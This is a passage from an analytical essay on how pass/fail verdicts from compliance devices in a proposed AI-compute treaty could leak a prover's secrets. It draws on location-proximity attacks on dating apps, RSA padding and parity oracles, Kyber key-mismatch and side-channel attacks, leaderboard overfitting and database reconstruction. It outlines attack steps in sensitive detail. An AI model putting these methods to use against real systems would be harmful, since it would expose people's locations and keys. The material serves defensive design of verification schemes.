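4. The attacker draws a circle with the filter distance as its radius around each of the three points. The target is where the circles meet.

Dhondt put the precision at about two metres, in remarks to TechCrunch that Slashdot's *Bumble and Hinge Allowed Stalkers To Pinpoint Users' Locations* quotes.

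The KU Leuven team moved in small steps partly because big jumps might have set off the apps' fraud detection, so their study doesn't show how few questions an attacker needs. Argyros, Petsios and colleagues had already proved in *Evaluating the Privacy Guarantees of Location Proximity Services* (2017) that an attacker who can ask "is the target within distance *r* of this point?" can search a circle of radius *r* with a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of *r*. They also proved that no fixed procedure can improve on that rate.

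The researchers also measured how many requests this takes in practice. Grindr at the time hid distances from users in some countries but still listed nearby people in order of distance. The researchers placed a second account of their own at a known distance and checked whether the target came before or after it in the list. Each check gave them one bit. Starting from a circle with a radius of 600 metres, they confined every target to less than 100 square metres, using an average of 58 requests. Halving the area perfectly with each answer would have taken 14 answers. Some of the extra requests only fetched further pages of the list, so the method needed at most about four times the theoretical number of answers, which gives a prover little extra protection.

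The apps' makers fixed the leak by rounding the coordinates themselves to three decimal places, which places a user only within a square about 111 metres across at the equator. Dhondt and colleagues later reported that all the location leaks had been fixed. In their paper, they had judged the same rounding insufficient when Grindr used it, especially in thinly populated areas. Tinder, which resisted the attack from the start, uses squares a mile across.

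Rounding the coordinates works because no series of questions can recover detail that is missing from the data behind the answers. If only the answers are rounded, that detail can still be recovered. On happn, for example, an attacker could move until the displayed distance changed from one round figure to the next, and would then know the exact distance. Foursquare's Swarm app assigned users to points on a grid but still calculated distances from their true positions, and Argyros and colleagues located 90% of its users to within 15 metres. Foursquare and Facebook then adopted the researchers' recommended design, which calculates distances from the grid points.

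A compliance device could likewise sort runs' totals into bands, each twice as high as the last, and discard the exact figures. About ten bands would cover the range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so four questions would identify a run's band and further questions would reveal nothing more. The treaty's ceiling would have to fall on a boundary between bands, because otherwise the device couldn't tell a run just under the ceiling from one just over it.

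However, a dating app stores one location per user, while a compute log has separate entries for many chips and days. If the verifier can choose which entries to add up, rounding the sum is like rounding the distance on happn, because the verifier can add chips until the rounded figure changes. To prevent this, the device would have to round the entries before the verifier chooses among them, or the treaty would have to specify which entries go into the sum.

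### Checking where a chip is

The existing checks most similar to the dating apps are those that locate AI chips. The leading method times a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is further away, because the network may have caused the delay. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) reports that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider only this method and physical inspection to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability helps enforcement, but searching for a chip's exact location also requires repeated checks.

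Suppose such a check reported only whether a chip was inside a region chosen by the verifier. In a country of 10 million square kilometres, ten answers would narrow the location to about 10,000 square kilometres, and 24 would narrow it to less than one. With current methods, the search would have to stop after roughly ten questions because the location estimates are too imprecise. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a location service based on internet delays, reports accuracy to within 100 km over a large part of the area it tested. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay-based checks as much less precise than GPS but good enough for export controls. Ten answers might still reveal a large data centre's location, since few areas of 10,000 square kilometres contain many large data centres.

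The comparison with dating apps has other limits. A stalker can claim to be anywhere, but a timing check works only from places with trusted servers. Searching for a chip's location through repeated queries may also be irrelevant under the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The company would therefore have no need to search, and the authorities would have no live access to the data. The search matters more if a rival state can query the check directly.

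### What slows the search down

A secret that changes during the search is harder to find only if it changes quickly. Argyros and colleagues tested Swarm on simulated users who moved at 60 km/h and updated their location every ten seconds. The attack took about seven seconds and located them to within 10 metres in 60% of trials. Against Facebook users moving at 40 km/h, only 40% of the results were within 110 metres.

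*Location Proximity Attacks against Mobile Targets*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, gives a result much more favourable to the target, mostly because each question in its model asks only whether the target is at one exact place. The target wanders at random along a row of *n* places, taking one step after each question. Even the best attacker needs between about *n*/3 and *n*/2 questions for an even chance of success, but a target who stood still would also take about *n*/2 such questions to find.

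The total for a finished training run doesn't change. The total for an unfinished run can only rise, so further training can invalidate a pass but not a fail. If the log records times, the verifier can avoid this problem by asking about the total at a fixed moment in the past.

Finding one of 1,024 equally likely values takes ten yes/no questions if every answer is true. The formula in Dagan, Filmus and colleagues' *The entropy of lies* (2018) adds only roughly three questions for each false answer that the device may give.

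Coarse thresholds are more effective at limiting what the verifier learns. If the treaty allowed only thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the verifier could sort runs into three groups but learn nothing more, provided it couldn't choose the dates or the chips.

The treaty could also allow only one question about each record, so that a verifier would learn a single bit about a run. This rule would have to cover overlapping records as well as repeated queries, because questions about 2,000 chips and 4,000 chips may draw on the same entries. It would also prevent the parties from running new classifiers on old logs, as Petrie and Aarne propose doing. It wouldn't protect information that several runs share. If a laboratory starts a similar run on the same cluster every month, a verifier could ask one question about each and know the cluster's speed fairly well after seven months.

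## What attacks on cryptosystems show about one-bit answers

The size of a training run is one number, so a verifier can find it by repeatedly halving a range. Many of a prover's other secrets, such as a private key, a message or a configuration file, have thousands of parts and no single scale to search along. Yes/no answers can still reveal more than fragments of such secrets. Cryptographers have had decades to test this, because servers kept giving one-bit answers by accident.

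### Recovering a message from odd and even

RSA, a widely used encryption method, treats a message as a number *m* smaller than a public number called the modulus. The sender raises *m* to a public power and keeps the remainder after dividing by the modulus. Only the holder of the private key can reverse this. But anyone can multiply two ciphertexts (encrypted messages) to get the ciphertext of the two messages' product, so an attacker who intercepts a ciphertext can double the message inside it without knowing the message.

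Suppose the modulus is 35, the public power is 11 and the message is 13, so the ciphertext is 27. The number 2 encrypts to 18, and 27 × 18 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 35. If the attacker sends 31 to the device that holds the private key, the device decrypts it to 26, which is twice 13.

Now suppose the device reveals only whether its result is even or odd. Cryptographers call this a parity oracle. Twice a whole number is even, so if 2*m* is less than 35, the answer is "even". If 2*m* is more than 35, the device gets 2*m* − 35, which is odd. An even answer therefore means *m* is at most 17. The attacker keeps doubling, and each answer shows which half of the remaining range contains the message.

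| Number decrypted | Remainder | Answer | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*m* | 26 | even | 0 to 17 |
| 4*m* | 17 | odd | 9 to 17 |
| 8*m* | 34 | even | 9 to 13 |
| 16*m* | 33 | odd | 11 to 13 |
| 32*m* | 31 | odd | 13 |

Five answers are enough in this example, though a few other messages would need a sixth. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the attacker would need about 2,048 answers to recover a message that nobody could find by guessing. The device reports only parity, but the attacker chooses inputs so that each answer shows which half of the remaining range contains the message. The same halving search finds the size of a training run.

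### A format error as an answer

Few real devices would reveal whether a secret is odd or even, but Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) that an attacker could use an ordinary error message instead.

The standard, PKCS #1, required senders to pad a message before encrypting it. A correctly padded block starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the data. Servers that used SSL 3.0, which protected web connections at the time, decrypted the block and sent an alert if the format was wrong. Any block that starts with 00 and 02 lies in one narrow band when read as a number, so a sender who received no alert learned that the hidden number was in that band.

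The attack uses this interval test as follows:

1. The attacker picks a multiplier *s*, multiplies the intercepted ciphertext by the encryption of *s*, and sends the result to the server.
2. If the server reports a format error, the attacker tries another multiplier.
3. If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows that *m* × *s*, after subtracting some multiple of the modulus, falls in the band. That leaves a set of narrow ranges in which *m* could lie.
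4. Further successes eliminate ranges until only one is left. The attacker then picks multipliers so that each success cuts the range roughly in half.

With a 1,024-bit key, about one random attempt in 364,000 has the right format. Bleichenbacher's formula allows for three such successes, which take about 1.1 million attempts. The rest of the attack takes only about 11,000 more, because the attacker then knows enough to pick multipliers that succeed about one time in 11. Bleichenbacher estimated the total at roughly a million attempts, and tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million.

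In the early stage, each answer carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit on average, because the attacker can almost always predict an error, so anyone judging the server by those answers would have thought it nearly safe. For some unusual key lengths, the right format is much easier to hit by chance, and Bleichenbacher calculated that about 8,000 attempts would be enough.

### One byte at a time

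Bleichenbacher's attack depends on RSA's arithmetic. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a similar leak in encryption that uses a shared secret key and doesn't rely on that arithmetic.

These systems encrypt data in fixed blocks, which are eight bytes long in Vaudenay's main example. The sender fills up the last block with one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on. In the common CBC mode, the receiver runs the cipher backwards on a block and then combines the result with the previous ciphertext block using XOR, an operation anyone can undo. An attacker can't run the cipher backwards but can replace the previous block, which changes the decrypted text in a predictable way.

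To find a block's last byte, the attacker puts a made-up block in front of it and changes the made-up block's final byte until the receiver accepts the padding. The decrypted text then most likely ends in 1. If so, and the attacker's byte is 74, the hidden byte is 74 XOR 1, which is 75. XORing this with the last byte of the original previous block gives the last byte of the message. The attacker then changes the made-up block's final byte so that the text ends in 2, and tries values for the byte before it until the last two bytes of the text are both 2.

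A byte has 256 possible values, so the attack takes about 128 attempts per byte on average, or 1,024 for a block of eight bytes. An ideal search would halve the possibilities with each question and need only eight questions per byte, making it about 16 times faster. The attack is still easy because it guesses each byte separately. Guessing all eight at once would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ attempts on average.

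Vaudenay found that receivers could leak this bit without sending an error. IPsec, which protects general internet traffic, discards a badly padded message and logs the error. Vaudenay argued that an attacker could probably read the receiver's inactivity as an answer. TLS, the successor to SSL, limited the damage by ending the session after a padding error. Because one wrong guess ends the session, the attacker has only a 1 in 256 chance of learning the last byte before that happens.

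### The leak that kept coming back

The designers of TLS knew about Bleichenbacher's attack, but they kept the old padding format for compatibility and told servers to respond identically to good and bad padding. Nearly 20 years later, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, checked whether servers did so. Scans in November 2017 found that 2.8% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Among the top 100, 27 were vulnerable, counting those that their owners had repaired since earlier scans.

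Many of these servers no longer sent a distinct error for bad padding. Some sent the same alert twice, while others reset the connection or let it time out. Böck and colleagues traced the problem to products from nine vendors and open-source projects. They also used Facebook's server to sign a message with its private key, without learning the key.

Facebook issued a fix within a week, but it was incomplete. When the researchers left out the last two messages of the connection procedure, the server waited for them if the padding was right and closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook then fixed that. Cisco declined to repair one discontinued product that supported no safer method, so its owners had no fix available.

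The number of queries an attacker needed depended on exactly what the server checked. Böck and colleagues cite averages from about 10,000 to 18 million queries for an improved version of the attack. A stricter format check also rejected some numbers inside the band, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

Padding errors in CBC had a similar history. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 included countermeasures, but the Information Security Group at Royal Holloway, University of London, reported attacks on every implementation that followed either version. The attacks exploited a remaining difference in timing, which Böck and colleagues note the TLS 1.2 standard had acknowledged.

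Even if a treaty allows a compliance device to output only "pass" or "fail", the verifier could therefore still learn more from how the device behaves. The device might take longer over large workloads, restart after certain errors, or request some records twice. Makers of web servers missed such differences for years, even though web servers are much easier to inspect than a device in a rival state's data centre.

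### Keys made of small numbers

Governments and companies are replacing RSA because a large quantum computer could break it. One replacement is ML-KEM (originally called Kyber), a US standard for agreeing on secret keys. Its private key is a list of small whole numbers, and an attacker can work them out from a device's yes/no answers if the device skips an important check.

In this attack, the attacker sends a malformed message and learns only whether the device derived the key that the attacker expected. The device acts as a plaintext-checking oracle, because its answer shows whether the attacker correctly guessed what it decrypted. The message is nearly all zeros, so the answer depends on only one number in the private key and on a setting that the attacker controls. In Kyber1024, where each number is between −2 and 2, one setting separates −2 and −1 from 0, 1 and 2. The next setting separates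 0 from 1 and 2, and so on.

In 2021, Qin, Cheng and colleagues, in *A Systematic Approach and Analysis of Key Mismatch Attacks*, worked out how many such questions a full key takes:

| Version | Numbers in the key | Range of each | Average questions | Lower bound, one number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber512 | 512 | −3 to 3 | 1,312 | 1,216 |
| Kyber768 | 768 | −2 to 2 | 1,774 | 1,632 |
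| Kyber1024 | 1,024 | −2 to 2 | 2,365 | 2,176 |

The attack is efficient because values near zero are common and the attacker tests for them early. In Kyber1024, each number contains about 2.03 bits of information and takes about 2.31 questions to find. The attack needs more questions than the lower bound only because the settings can't split the values in every possible way.

Even a very low limit on queries may not protect such a key. Earlier results had suggested that reusing a Kyber512 key fewer than 40 times might be acceptable. *The Perils of Limited Key Reuse* (Guo, Mårtensson and Åström, 2024) showed that two queries could push all three versions of Kyber below their claimed security levels. Breaking the keys would then take less computation than their designers claimed, though it would still not be easy.

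Their attack has two advantages over the basic version. First, the attacker packs questions about many numbers into one message and compares the device's key with a long list of candidates, so an answer can carry many bits instead of one. Second, the public key contains equations involving the private key, so learning some of the numbers makes it easier to calculate the rest. Rowstron's cap of 80 bits would also give less protection if the verifier had other information that linked the parts of the secret.

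### Attacks on current hardware

ML-KEM blocks the basic attack with a step called the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform. The device re-encrypts the decrypted message and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they don't match, it outputs a random key, so the attacker can't tell what the message decrypted to. However, the device's power use during the comparison can reveal whether they matched.

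In *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*, Ranney, Makaram and colleagues (2026) measured power use while the hardware compared ciphertexts with their re-encrypted versions. They altered valid ciphertexts slightly, so that the two versions differed either a little or a lot. A large difference changes more bits during the comparison and uses more power, which lets an attacker tell the two cases apart. Each result gives the attacker an inequality that involves the private key. About 6,000 results are enough to solve for an ML-KEM-512 key if all are correct, or up to 8,000 if a tenth are wrong.

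On a microcontroller, power readings identified the result correctly 94.8% of the time. On an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, accuracy rose with the amount of ciphertext the chip compared at once. It was 62.9% for 32 bits, which is too low to recover a key, 99.1% for 128 bits, and 100% for 512 bits.

Ranney and colleagues also tested masking, which splits sensitive values into random shares so that no single share reveals them. Readings from their masked FPGA design were 97.9% accurate with four shares and 98.5% with six. The chip processed the extra shares in parallel, which made the signal clearer, even though adding shares should have improved security. Ranney and colleagues suggest limiting how often a device reuses a key, so that an attacker can collect fewer readings.

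Poilbout, Roche and Imbert (2025), in *Handling Noisy Plaintext Checking Oracles with SPiRiT*, and Hermelink, Mårtensson and Tran (2025), in *Noise-Tolerant Plaintext-Checking Oracle Attacks*, developed methods that work when many of the answers are unreliable. Balon, Cassiers and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong is the FO-Calypse, Really?*, studied how well attackers can obtain the answers from masked software. Das (2026), in *Incomplete Ciphertext Comparison in ML-KEM*, concluded that an ordinary programming mistake, an incomplete comparison step, can cause a device to give away its private key.

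The hardware attacks require physical access, which a prover would be unwise to give a verifier. But Cankaya's design puts some of the verifier's machines inside the prover's facility, so the prover would have to make sure they could measure only the data the prover fed them.

### When a fault gives the answer

An attacker can also get one-bit answers by disturbing a computation. Suppose a chip works through the bits of a private key and uses a certain stored value only when the current bit is 1. The attacker corrupts that value at the right moment, perhaps with a brief drop in voltage. If the output is still correct, the chip didn't use the value, so the bit is 0. If the output is wrong, the bit is 1.

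Having the chip check its output and withhold it if it is wrong doesn't stop the attacker from learning just as much, because silence then means 1 and a normal output means 0. *Checking Before Output May Not Be Enough Against Fault-Based Cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) makes this point. Faults can also be used to undo a repair. Qin and colleagues describe an attack on lattice systems that injects a fault to bring back the plaintext-checking oracle, and then recovers the key with the usual questions.

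A compliance device has the same problem because it can pass a workload, fail it, or give no verdict. Suppose a verifier can corrupt the stored log of one accelerator, and the device gives no verdict when a log it needs is damaged. The verifier then asks about a training run. If it receives a verdict, that accelerator took no part in the run, and if it receives none, the accelerator probably did. By repeating this with other accelerators, the verifier could learn which machines the prover used, even if every verdict it received was a pass.

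Failures could also lead to further disclosure. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that reveals more and more until they can identify the cause. An honest verifier needs such a procedure, but it would give a hostile one a reason to provoke faults, unless the parties also budget for them.

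### How cryptographers repaired the checks

TLS counters Bleichenbacher's attack by making all errors look alike. Before decrypting, the server generates a random secret. If the padding is wrong, the server continues with the random secret instead of stopping. The attacker knows neither that secret nor the real one, so the connection fails at the same later step whether or not the padding was correct.

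Authenticated encryption deals with the problem earlier. The sender attaches a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute, and the receiver checks the tag before it looks at the padding. Since an attacker can't compute a valid tag for an altered message, the receiver rejects every altered message in the same way. The order of the checks matters because TLS 1.0 messages could also include a tag, but the server had to check the padding first, which left Vaudenay's padding test ahead of the tag check.

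Vaudenay first thought authentication was more than the problem required, but he changed his mind after David Wagner found an attack on a simpler repair that used an ordinary hash. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) extended the padding attack to other formats and also argued for authenticated encryption.

The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform gives a similar guarantee when the sender and receiver share no secret key for making a tag. An honest sender encrypts a message by a fixed procedure, so the receiver can repeat the procedure on the decrypted message and check that the ciphertexts match. A crafted ciphertext fails this check, whatever the private key contains.

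With any of these repairs, the attacker can predict the answer, because an altered message always fails and an honest one passes. The answers therefore reveal nothing about the secret, however many times the attacker asks, provided that the timing, power use and connection behaviour are just as predictable.

### How far the comparison holds

The cryptographic attackers faced a fixed rule, the server's format check, and learned about the secret by sending inputs with a known mathematical relationship to it. A verifier can usually change the rule but not the inputs, because the prover has already run the workload and committed to the records. If the rule and its threshold are also fixed, these attacks don't carry over.

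A verifier who can choose the rule may not need to choose the input. Asking whether *m* is at most 17 gives the same information as doubling *m* and asking whether the result is odd. How much the verifier can learn depends on what the rule can examine. An adjustable threshold lets the verifier find one total, while a rule that searches for text lets it recover a secret piece by piece, much as Vaudenay's attacker did.

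Suppose the verifier may ask whether any record contains a phrase of its choice, with the stated aim of finding banned datasets. It knows the prover's configuration files contain the words "project name:" followed by an eight-letter code name. It asks whether the records contain "project name: a", then "project name: b", and so on until it gets a yes, then moves on to the second letter. Finding the whole name this way takes a little over 100 questions on average, although there are about 209 billion possible names. Limiting the verifier to a fixed list of banned phrases would prevent the attack.

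If the verifier can run arbitrary programs on the records, it has all of the cryptographic attacker's power and more. A program can read any bit of any file and return it as a pass or fail, so the verifier doesn't need special arithmetic or a known format. The verifier can also learn more from each answer by computing over the whole record and choosing the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. Cankaya wants the screening software to be programmable and the evidence detailed enough to check for almost any violation. That would help the parties keep up with new AI methods, but a hostile program could read the same detail.

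A verifier may also be able to influence the input. Wagner's attack required control over only part of a message, and the sender attached that part to a secret. AI companies similarly often add confidential instructions to their customers' prompts. Suppose the treaty has a fixed rule that flags inputs of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) or more, and the verifier's agents pose as customers. If a prompt of 8,000 tokens passes and one of 9,000 fails, the hidden instructions are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long. The verifier can narrow this range with more prompts if it can select its own jobs for checking. Sampling jobs at random would make that much harder.

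Some of Cankaya's optional checks would give the verifier even more direct influence. Cankaya suggests making records harder to fake by combining a model's internal values with numbers that the verifier supplies during the run. This would probably be safe if the verifier received only a hash of the result. If it could also ask whether the result was above some threshold, it could mount something close to a chosen-input attack on the model.

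Speed is another difference. At one verdict a day, a million questions would take more than 2,700 years, and the 1,312 questions needed for a Kyber512 key would take about three and a half years. But Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it released a separate verdict on each workload, and the verifier could choose the questions, even Bleichenbacher's original attack would be fast enough to be practical.

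The fixes for these attacks only partly apply to compliance checks. An encrypted connection still works if the sender learns nothing from its errors, but a verifier needs to learn from the answers whether the prover has complied. A compliance device therefore can't make every answer predictable, but it can do so for questions outside the agreement. If it rejects any program that isn't signed by both parties before that program reads any records, the verifier gets the same refusal whatever the records contain.

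## How many questions a confidential record can answer: results from adaptive data analysis

Cryptographers repaired their systems by making the answers predictable, so that they reveal nothing. A compliance check can't go that far, because the verifier has to learn something from it. Statisticians who study adaptive data analysis have a more similar problem. They want many useful answers from one dataset, and they have worked out roughly how many it can supply before the person asking knows too much about it. Their usual example is the holdout described earlier, where researchers who keep consulting it and adjusting their model end up with a score that makes the model look better than it is.

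### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, publishes a set of test examples but keeps the correct labels secret. Contestants submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how each list scored on part of the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can get a good score:

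1. Submit *k* lists of random yes/no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least as well as chance.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the lists kept.
4. Submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels. A random list gets about 2,000 of them right, give or take 32. The lists that the contestant keeps were lucky and get about 2,025 right on average, so each has a 50.6% chance of being right about any given label. Voting adds these small advantages together. If the contestant submits 1,000 random lists and keeps 500, about 253 of the 500 votes on a typical label will be correct, give or take 11. The majority is then right on about 61% of the labels.

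Blum and Hardt proved that the apparent advantage is of order √(*k*/*n*) after *k* lists are scored on *n* labels. With 100 lists instead of 1,000, the contestant would reach about 54%. Their experiment used 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard, and the contestant didn't need to know which ones. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

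The contestant uses each score only to see whether a list did better or worse than chance, so the attack also works with one-bit answers like the yes/no verdicts of a compliance check. The contestant can also write all the random lists in advance, because only the final submission depends on the scores. Making a verifier submit its questions before it hears any verdicts therefore wouldn't prevent this attack.

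The attack also works when the verifier may ask only about large groups of jobs. Suppose a prover ran 4,000 jobs, about half of them classified, and every verdict has to cover all 4,000. The verifier could guess at random whether each job was classified, ask whether at least half the guesses were right, and repeat with new guesses. After 1,000 verdicts it could label any given job correctly about 61% of the time, and after 4,000 about 71%.

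### Answering only when there is a new record

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many lists a contestant submits. The leaderboard's error then grows with the logarithm of *k* instead of its square root.

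The random-guess attack gained little against the Ladder, because each new record makes the next one harder to set by luck. The Ladder also had little effect on honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest with the Ladder, the ranking was almost the same.

Others soon found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who tests one variable at a time, notes which one caused the last published jump in score, adds it to the model and starts again. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant with unlimited accounts could use a new one for every submission, since a new account has no previous best. Allied verifiers could do the same if each had its own allowance. According to the same paper, keeping the error to 0.01 would require about a million test examples,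 more than most competitions have.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that leaderboards with several criteria are easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks, using random "routers" that send each question to one of two models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only new records in one overall score, the final router falsely appeared to be the best model in 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard instead published the task scores of any router that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Having more criteria gives entries more ways to qualify, so the leaderboard publishes results more often. A treaty with ten rules that the verifier can weight as it likes would have a similar weakness.

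Allouah and Duchi also proved that naming only the winner doesn't solve this. The attacker submits two entries, one whose score depends on the unknown quantity and one whose score the attacker has set, and sees which wins. By repeating this with different set scores, the attacker can find the unknown quantity by binary search, just as a verifier can find the size of a training run by moving a threshold.

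In practice, reusing test data has often done little harm. Allouah and Duchi cite a study that collected fresh data for well-known image benchmarks and found that the models that did better on the original data mostly did better on the new data too. They also cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. But most of those contestants wanted models that worked, so their results are little evidence about a verifier that wants the data itself.

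### Rebuilding a database from approximate counts

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) asked how inaccurate a database's answers have to be to keep its contents secret. In their model, each of *n* people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a disease. A user can query how many people in a chosen group have a 1, and the database gives an approximate count. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks that Dinur and Nissim found.

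In one attack, the attacker asks for a count over every possible group of the *n* people, which takes 2ⁿ queries, and then looks for any list of secret bits that fits all the answers. If each answer is off by at most 5% of *n*, that list must be correct for at least 80% of the people.

To see why, suppose a list is wrong about more than 20% of the people. Then either more than 10% have a 1 but are listed as 0, or more than 10% have a 0 but are listed as 1. In the first case, one of the attacker's queries covered exactly the people wrongly listed as 0. The true count for that query is more than 10% of *n*, but the list predicts zero. No reported count can be within 5% of *n* of both, so the answer would have ruled the list out. The same reasoning covers the second case.

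Nobody can ask 2ⁿ queries about a large database, but the other attack needs only a multiple of *n* random ones. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard and fast method for problems with many linear constraints, to find a list that fits the answers. This works if the error in each count is well below √*n*, because the number of people the attacker gets wrong grows with the square of the error. With 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. The attacker gets something like 100 people wrong if the counts are off by about 10, but the theorem gives no guarantee if they are off by about 100.

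The attacker can pick groups using facts it already knows, such as age or job, so it never has to ask about a person by name. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues report that some of them carried out such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect the data behind its statistics. The US Census Bureau ran a much larger attack on its own data in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

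Errors above √*n* stop this attack but don't guarantee privacy. For example, a database operator could discard a random half of the records and answer from the rest. Nobody could reconstruct three-quarters of the secrets, because half are gone, but the answers might reveal everything about the remaining half. Queries that count how many records fall below some value need much less noise than queries about arbitrary groups, because they give the attacker less varied information. That favours a treaty with a short list of permitted question types.

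### Precision times number

Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how many answers such a reconstruction takes. *AuditLock* proposes a way for statistical offices to test synthetic data, which imitates a confidential file, before they release it. The office fixes all the comparisons in advance, then runs them on protected records that nobody has consulted. To show why the comparisons must be fixed in advance, Opoku and Banahene simulated an analyst who knows which records are in the audit but not their yes/no labels, and who can request averages of those labels.

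Each query gives every record a random plus or minus sign and returns the average of the signed labels, so each answer is a linear equation in the unknown labels. With 400 records, a simple least-squares method got 64% of the labels right after 40 queries, 84% after 200, and all of them after 400. A method that also used the fact that every label is a yes or a no recovered all the labels in at least 90% of trials with 0.55*n* queries, and in every trial with 0.6*n*, where *n* is the number of records. For 400 records, that is 220 and 240 queries.

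Opoku and Banahene then made the answers less precise:

| Precision of each average | Queries needed to recover every label |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.55*n* to 0.6*n* |
| Rounded to steps of 0.1/√*n* | 0.55*n* to 0.6*n* |
| Rounded to steps of 0.3/√*n* | 0.7*n* |
| Rounded to steps of 1/√*n* | at most 1 success in 20 trials, even with 1.2*n* |

They conclude that the important quantity is the amount of information in the answers, "their precision times their number". They advise offices to limit the number of queries and to treat an audit as used up once it has answered about *n*/2 adaptive queries at full precision.

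An exact average over 400 records carries about five bits, which is why fewer than 400 answers can determine 400 labels. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, so a verifier would need at least 400 verdicts to be sure of every label. But the bottom row of the table counts only perfect recoveries, so it understates what a verifier could learn. Blum and Hardt's attack extracts some information about every label using only "better" or "worse" answers, and a verifier that correctly labels 80% of a prover's jobs might still harm the prover badly.

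### A holdout that can be reused

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts consult a holdout set many times. It works because an analyst usually already has an estimate from the training data and needs the holdout set only to check whether that estimate is wrong.

The operator chooses a tolerance *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. A query is any function that scores each record from 0 to 1, such as whether the model labels it correctly. The algorithm then works as follows:

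1. It adds random noise to *T* and keeps the result as its working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it refuses to answer.
3. It calculates the average score on the training data and on the holdout, and takes the difference.
4. It compares the difference with the working threshold plus some fresh noise.
5. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
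6. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, takes one unit off the budget, and draws new noise for the working threshold.

Most of the time, then, the analyst learns only that the training estimate was about right.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with random labels. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes, so no model could really be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and combined the best 500. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting model seemed to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it was no better than chance on fresh data. When the analyst used Thresholdout to choose the attributes, the reported accuracy stayed within the tolerance of 0.04. In another test, 20 of the attributes did predict the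 label slightly, and the analyst still built a good model from them.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy. If no single record can affect the answers much, the analyst's next question can't depend much on any single record either, which makes it hard to overfit to the holdout. Thresholdout satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2*B*/(σ*n*), which depends on the budget *B* but not directly on the number of queries. To keep the answers accurate, σ has to shrink as the number of queries grows, but only logarithmically.

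For 1,000 queries, an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formal theorem requires a holdout of about 1.7 million records. Raising the number of queries to a million increases that only to about 2.8 million. Keeping 1,000 queries but raising the budget to ten increases it to about 17 million. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee and are probably far too cautious. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than the proof requires, and 10,000 records were enough.

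### Why passes can be almost free

Thresholdout uses little of its budget on most answers because it relies on the sparse vector technique. This technique compares a series of private quantities with a noisy threshold and uses the budget only for those that come out above it.

Changing one record in *n* moves any average, and its difference from the training average, by at most 1/*n*. If 1,000 comparisons in a row come out below the threshold, they would all still do so with one record changed, as long as the working threshold were 1/*n* higher. The algorithm draws the threshold's noise only once for the whole series, and a value 1/*n* higher was almost as likely. The 1,000 answers together therefore reveal about as much about that record as one answer would. Each comparison that comes out above the threshold needs its own allowance, because the noise added to it has to hide the record's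 effect on that particular answer.

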